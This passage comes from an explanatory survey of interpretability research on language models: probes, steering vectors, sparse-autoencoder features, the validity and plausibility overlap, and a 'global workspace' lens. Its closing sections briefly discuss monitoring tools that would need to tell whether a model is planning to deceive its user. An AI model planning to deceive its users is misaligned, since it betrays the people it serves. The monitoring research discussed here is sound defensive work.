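Leaving out one object at a time is a fairly lenient test, however. The regression can learn where Orion is and place one of its stars nearby, because the model associates the two names. Leaving out whole regions of the sky would be a stricter test. The sphere was also weak when the prompts asked about other things, such as an object's temperature. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not change any activations, and they leave open what the sphere does. The models can state the coordinates of stars far more accurately than they can be read from the sphere, so the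 models must also store that information in another form.

### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

Curves are hard to recognise in a sparse autoencoder's list of separate directions. Four features pointing along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can rebuild every point on a circle, with at most two active at once. Seven features, one for each day of the week, can rebuild the days with only one active at a time and a smaller sum of scores, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The order of the days can then be seen only in the angles between the seven features.

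In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data made by adding points from known curves and surfaces. The autoencoder worked best when about four features could be active at once, and a small group of features then covered each shape. With fewer, the shapes broke into pieces, and with more, many redundant features responded to the same points. In language models, they found a fragmented mixture of these outcomes, which they call dilution.

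Together, such fragments can still capture the whole curve. Gurnee and colleagues first found Haiku's representation of character count as ten separate features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Combining the two or three features active at a time closely reproduced the curve. But steering with a single feature is unreliable. Raising the score of a Tuesday feature pushes the activation outwards in Tuesday's direction, whereas moving it to Wednesday would require going round the circle.

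Bhalla and colleagues regroup the fragments by looking for features that tend to be active together or that are rarely active at the same time. This method recovered every shape in the artificial data. It is less reliable in real models, where one feature often responds to several unrelated things.

### Concepts without an order

Days, ages and character counts all have an order that researchers know in advance, but most everyday concepts do not. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of locating a concept in four models, using days, years, animals, countries, vehicles and plants. They picked random points from the shape each method found, moved the model's activations towards those points, and checked the resulting text. If a method has found a good shape for animals, the model should write only about animals, and about many different ones.

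Flat subspaces that can be offset from the origin worked better than single directions or subspaces through the origin. Suppose the activations for three animals are (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, 2). The vertical line x = 5 contains all three, but no line through the origin does. The offset of 5 moves the activation to the region for animals, and the position along the line determines which animal it represents.

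Most of the advantage came from the offset, not the choice of directions. This suggests that a concept's location matters, which again fits regions better than directions. But the comparison may understate how well single directions work, because the benchmark multiplies each direction by random numbers centred on zero, so about half of the samples would point away from the concept. Asking the model to write about the concept worked at least as well as most of the methods, and none consistently beat it.

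For days and years, steering along a curve worked about as well as the best methods. Appapogu and colleagues did not test it on animals, countries, vehicles or plants, because fitting the curve requires concepts that have an order. We therefore don't know whether such concepts lie on curved surfaces. Researchers could look for these surfaces with Bhalla and colleagues' way of regrouping features, which doesn't need an order. Steering along any surfaces they found would show whether the model uses them.

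## What a vector reading of a model can establish

Someone who reports finding a concept in a language model's activations may mean that the information is there, or that the model uses it to produce its output. Lee and colleagues complain that papers on linear representations often fail to distinguish these two claims. A probe can support only the first.

### Reading what the model ignores

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Its activation at a middle layer contains two numbers: *x* is 1 if the reviewer liked the film and −1 if not, and *y* is 1 if the review has more words of praise than of criticism and −1 otherwise. Later layers compute the score 2*x*, answer "favourable" if it is positive, and ignore *y*. The two numbers agree in nine reviews out of ten, but differ on remarks like "not bad at all". A probe that reads only *y* will be right about the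 reviewer's opinion 90 per cent of the time, even though the model takes its information about that opinion from *x* and doesn't use *y*.

We can see the mistake by changing each variable separately. For an unfavourable review, changing *y* from −1 to 1 leaves the score at −2, but changing *x* raises it to 2.

But interventions can mislead too. Suppose there is a third number, *z*, which is 0 for every ordinary review, and the score is really 2*x* + 4*z*. A researcher who thinks sentiment lies along the direction (0, 1, 1) copies a favourable review's position on that direction into an unfavourable review. This adds (0, 1, 1) to (−1, −1, 0) and gives (−1, 0, 1). The score rises from −2 to 2 and the answer flips, even though the model never uses this direction to score ordinary reviews. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned of this kind of illusion in 2024. Changing *y* and *z* separately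 would reveal it, as would checking whether the model ever produces activations like the edited one.

Both kinds of evidence therefore need controls. A probe should be more accurate than one that reads the same number of random directions, and it should work on words it was not trained on. A steering vector should have a larger effect than a random vector of the same length, and it should not change unrelated answers. Removing a direction should impair the model more than removing a random one, though this shows only that the model relies on some information in that direction, without identifying what the information is.

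### Why some steering vectors fail

Even a vector that passes these tests on average may work badly on individual inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025) looked for the reason in the activations used to build the vectors. One of the 36 behaviours he studied is a preference for small immediate rewards. A typical question offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. Braun recorded the activation at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat with the impatient answer filled in, and again with the patient one, then subtracted the patient activation from the impatient one. The steering vector for impatience is the average of 250 such differences.

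He then added each vector to the model's activations on 500 new questions and measured how much the matching answer's score rose relative to the other answer's. Daniel Tan and colleagues had found in 2024 that this kind of steering often moves individual answers the wrong way, and that much the same behaviours were hard to steer in two different models.

One of the two geometric predictors Braun tested is directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. If two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the steering vector is their average, (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If they give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosines are only 0.32. The individual differences are equally long in both cases, but in the second, most of the change between a question's two answers lies outside the steering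 vector's direction.

The other predictor is how well the activations for matching and non-matching answers separate along the steering vector. Braun divided the distance between the two averages by the typical spread around them. If the spread follows a bell curve, a cut halfway between the averages sorts 98 per cent of activations correctly when this ratio is 4 and 69 per cent when it is 1.

Across the 36 behaviours, both measures had statistically significant correlations with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions on which steering backfired. For the six most steerable behaviours, the individual differences pointed much the same way as the steering vector. For the six least steerable, they were scattered, and some were at right angles to it. The two measures also correlate with each other, so they are not independent explanations. A researcher can calculate both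 before steering, which makes them useful warnings, but results from one model don't establish a level of either measure below which steering will fail.

A shortage of examples doesn't explain the failures, because for most behaviours a vector built from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly. That could be right. The curves for weekdays and ages show one way it can happen, since a step in a straight line leaves the curve. But scattered differences could also mean that the questions in a set don't all test the same behaviour.

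Poor separation along the steering vector doesn't prove non-linearity either. Suppose the matching answers give (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and the non-matching ones give (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The steering vector is (2, 0), and the two groups overlap along it, with values of 4 and −2 against 2 and −4. But a different linear probe, which subtracts the second number from the first, separates them perfectly, giving 1 for both matching answers and −1 for both non-matching ones.

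Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector that steers a behaviour is not necessarily *the* direction along which the model represents it.

### A direction with two meanings

A vector can also be mislabeled even if it steers a model reliably. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied arguments such as "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats." This argument is valid because its conclusion follows from the premises, even though the conclusion is false. People tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and the language models in the study did too.

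| Argument | Conclusion | Correct answers, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| valid | true | 100% |
| valid | false | 61% |
| invalid | false | 98% |
| invalid | true | 68% |

The model scored 39 percentage points higher on valid arguments when the conclusion was true, and 31 points higher on invalid ones when the conclusion was false. The study averages these two differences to measure bias, which gives 0.35. A score of 0 would mean that plausibility has no influence.

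The researchers calculated a validity vector by subtracting the average activation for arguments the model called invalid from the average for those it called valid. They made a plausibility vector in the same way from single statements that the model called true or false. In the layers where steering worked best, the cosine between the two vectors was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models. As controls, they used vectors for whether a request is harmless and for whether one term is more general than another. The control vectors' cosines with the validity vector were between −0.17 and 0.13.

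If two directions have a cosine of 0.6, a step of length 1 along one also moves 0.6 along the other. Adding the plausibility vector changed the models' judgments of validity in some late layers, and adding the validity vector changed their judgments of truth. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a cosine 0.1 higher went with a bias about 0.06 higher.

Overlap doesn't explain all of the bias. Qwen2.5-32B's bias fell from 0.35 to 0.10 when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, but across the models the overlap was about the same with and without written reasoning. Some of the overlap may also come from the similarity of the answers "valid" and "true", since Bertolazzi and colleagues took their vectors from the position just before the model answers. Having the model answer with arbitrary letters whose meanings change from prompt to prompt would test this.

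They also calculated the difference between the average activations for the two tasks. Adding 1.5 times this vector at a well-chosen layer cut the bias of Qwen2.5-32B to 0.07, but raised its accuracy only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. The edit mostly made the model's errors depend less on plausibility, and didn't make it much better at logic. Anyone who names a direction "validity" after seeing it change judgments of validity should therefore also check its effect on judgments of truth.

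### Words a model is ready to say

Probes and steering vectors begin with a concept that the researcher has chosen. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead get a vector for every token in the model's vocabulary. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation affects what the model is likely to say, now or later in the text. For an activation *h*, the score of a word *w* is

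score(*w*) = *u*(*w*) · *Jh*

Here *u*(*w*) is the vector the model uses to calculate the final score of the word *w*. Each entry in the matrix *J* measures how much one number in the last layer's activation changes when one number in *h* changes, averaged over a thousand texts and all later positions in them.

Averaging over many texts distinguishes directions that raise a word's score in general from those that raise it only in one context. Suppose a push in one direction raises the score of "eight" by 6 in a text about spiders' legs and has no effect in 99 other texts. Its average effect is 0.06. A push in another direction that raises the score by 2 in every text has an average effect of 2, so the lens will associate this second direction with "eight".

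The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so combinations of the lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the workspace as only the part of an activation that a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can reproduce with no negative weights. This part accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance of activations in any layer. For vectors representing particular concepts, the median share is 6 to 7 per cent.

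The model uses this workspace even though it is small. When asked how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", the answer became 6. For 90 such questions, they used a probe to represent the unspoken step and split the probe's vector into a workspace part and a remainder. Swapping the workspace part produced the new answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. The rate for the remainder fell to 6 per cent when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the workspace in later layers.

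The study also shows that a model can use information in one task and not in another, even when the information is readable in both. After a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, and its choice of author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected a French sentence in it. The pattern held across eight passages.

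Anthropic, whose researchers did the work, also says that Claude could still hold a normal conversation without the workspace but lost more complex abilities. The lens has vectors only for concepts expressed as single tokens, so it misses many others. Its output is a list of words, so it doesn't show whether the workspace also records how those words are related.

### Who did what to whom

A sentence about a model planning to deceive its user involves the same concepts as one about a user planning to deceive a model, but only the first describes a dangerous model. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the workspace distinguishes such pairs of sentences. They gave each of three open models 2,400 sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. Each person appeared both as the one acting and as the one acted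 on, and both early and late in the sentence, so word order alone could not reveal the role.

The table shows how often a linear probe at the end of the sentence identified a person's role. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Part of the activation | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of it | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| all except the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
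| random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The random control used 16 directions, the same number as the lens vectors in the workspace part. In a model with 5,120 dimensions, 16 random directions keep about 0.3 per cent of a typical vector's squared length, but they still carried slightly more information about roles than the workspace part did. Non-linear probes did not reverse this order.

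The high scores in the top rows also need careful interpretation. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs of people and tested it on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below 50 per cent for every part of the activation, which they attribute to the set-up of the test. When the probe read from the person's own word instead, it reached 59 to 64 per cent on new pairs with the whole activation and 51 to 52 per cent with the workspace. These results are modest evidence of a general direction for roles in the whole activation and show almost no sign of one in the workspace.

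The steering test measured the gap in a model's answers between two kinds of sentence. When the question was who had treated someone, for example, the log odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" averaged 8.6 if the doctor had done it and −1.7 if the lawyer had, a gap of 10.3. A push that changes who fills the role should change this gap, whereas one that merely favours the word "doctor" might add 1 to both figures and leave the gap the same. In the two Gemma models, the pushes shifted the answers in the intended direction. But in all three models, they changed the gap no more than control pushes did, such as a push along the vector for someone not in the sentence.

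This negative result is weak because a check on the editing method failed. Swapping one person's lens vector for another's, as with the spider and the ant, should have made the model name the other person more often. The swap changed that probability by less than half a percentage point in every model, so the edits may have been too weak to change a role. The strongest words in the lens were a mixture of noise and grammatical terms such as "noun" and "pronoun". The workspace tested in these models may therefore be a poorer version of the one in Claude.

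Removing the ten most active lens vectors at the person's word gave a more complicated result. In this table, specific damage is the share of the model's margin lost on questions about roles, minus the share lost on questions about which person fits a professional description.

| Model | Correct roles before | Correct roles after | Specific damage | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
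| Qwen3.6-27B | 79% | 77% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88% | 74% | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99% | 74% | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Dawlah and colleagues report Gemma-3-27B-IT as the exception, and they found the same damage with three versions of the lens. They discount the similar figure for Gemma-3-12B because the two kinds of question were not equally hard for that model and it got worse at both. The contrast between the models is therefore less sharp than "one out of three" suggests. Gemma-3-27B-IT is also the only one of the three trained to follow instructions, and it is larger than the other Gemma, so the study can't show which difference matters.

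The exception is the opposite of the film-review case, because the model depends on something in the workspace but a probe can't read the role from it. Possibly the workspace holds the filler ("doctor") in a form that another part of the activation links to its role. Removing the filler would then break the link even though the role was never in the workspace. The study covers only one layer of each model and short English sentences, and it tests what this representation contains, not whether the models represent roles at all. The edits that moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, and the exchange of tags between Greg and Laura, are good evidence that some models represent them.

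### Matching the test to the claim

A list of active concepts is not a proposition. If a monitoring tool shows "model", "user" and "deceive", the model may be planning a deception, suspecting one, or reading a story about one. To establish more than which concepts are active, researchers have to specify what kind of structure they claim to have found, because each kind requires a different test.

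| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is a direction | Add the same vector in many contexts | Random vectors of the same length do as much, or the effect reverses from one input to the next |
| The concept is a curve or surface | Move the activation along it in small steps | The output jumps between a few fixed states |
| The activation binds concepts to roles | Exchange two fillers, including pairs not used to find the roles | The output still has the original roles |

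A simple first check of the monitoring tool is to give the model both sentences about deception and compare the readouts. If the readouts are the same, the tool can't tell who is deceiving whom. If they differ, researchers would still have to swap the two roles in the activations and see whether the model then responds as if it had read the other sentence.
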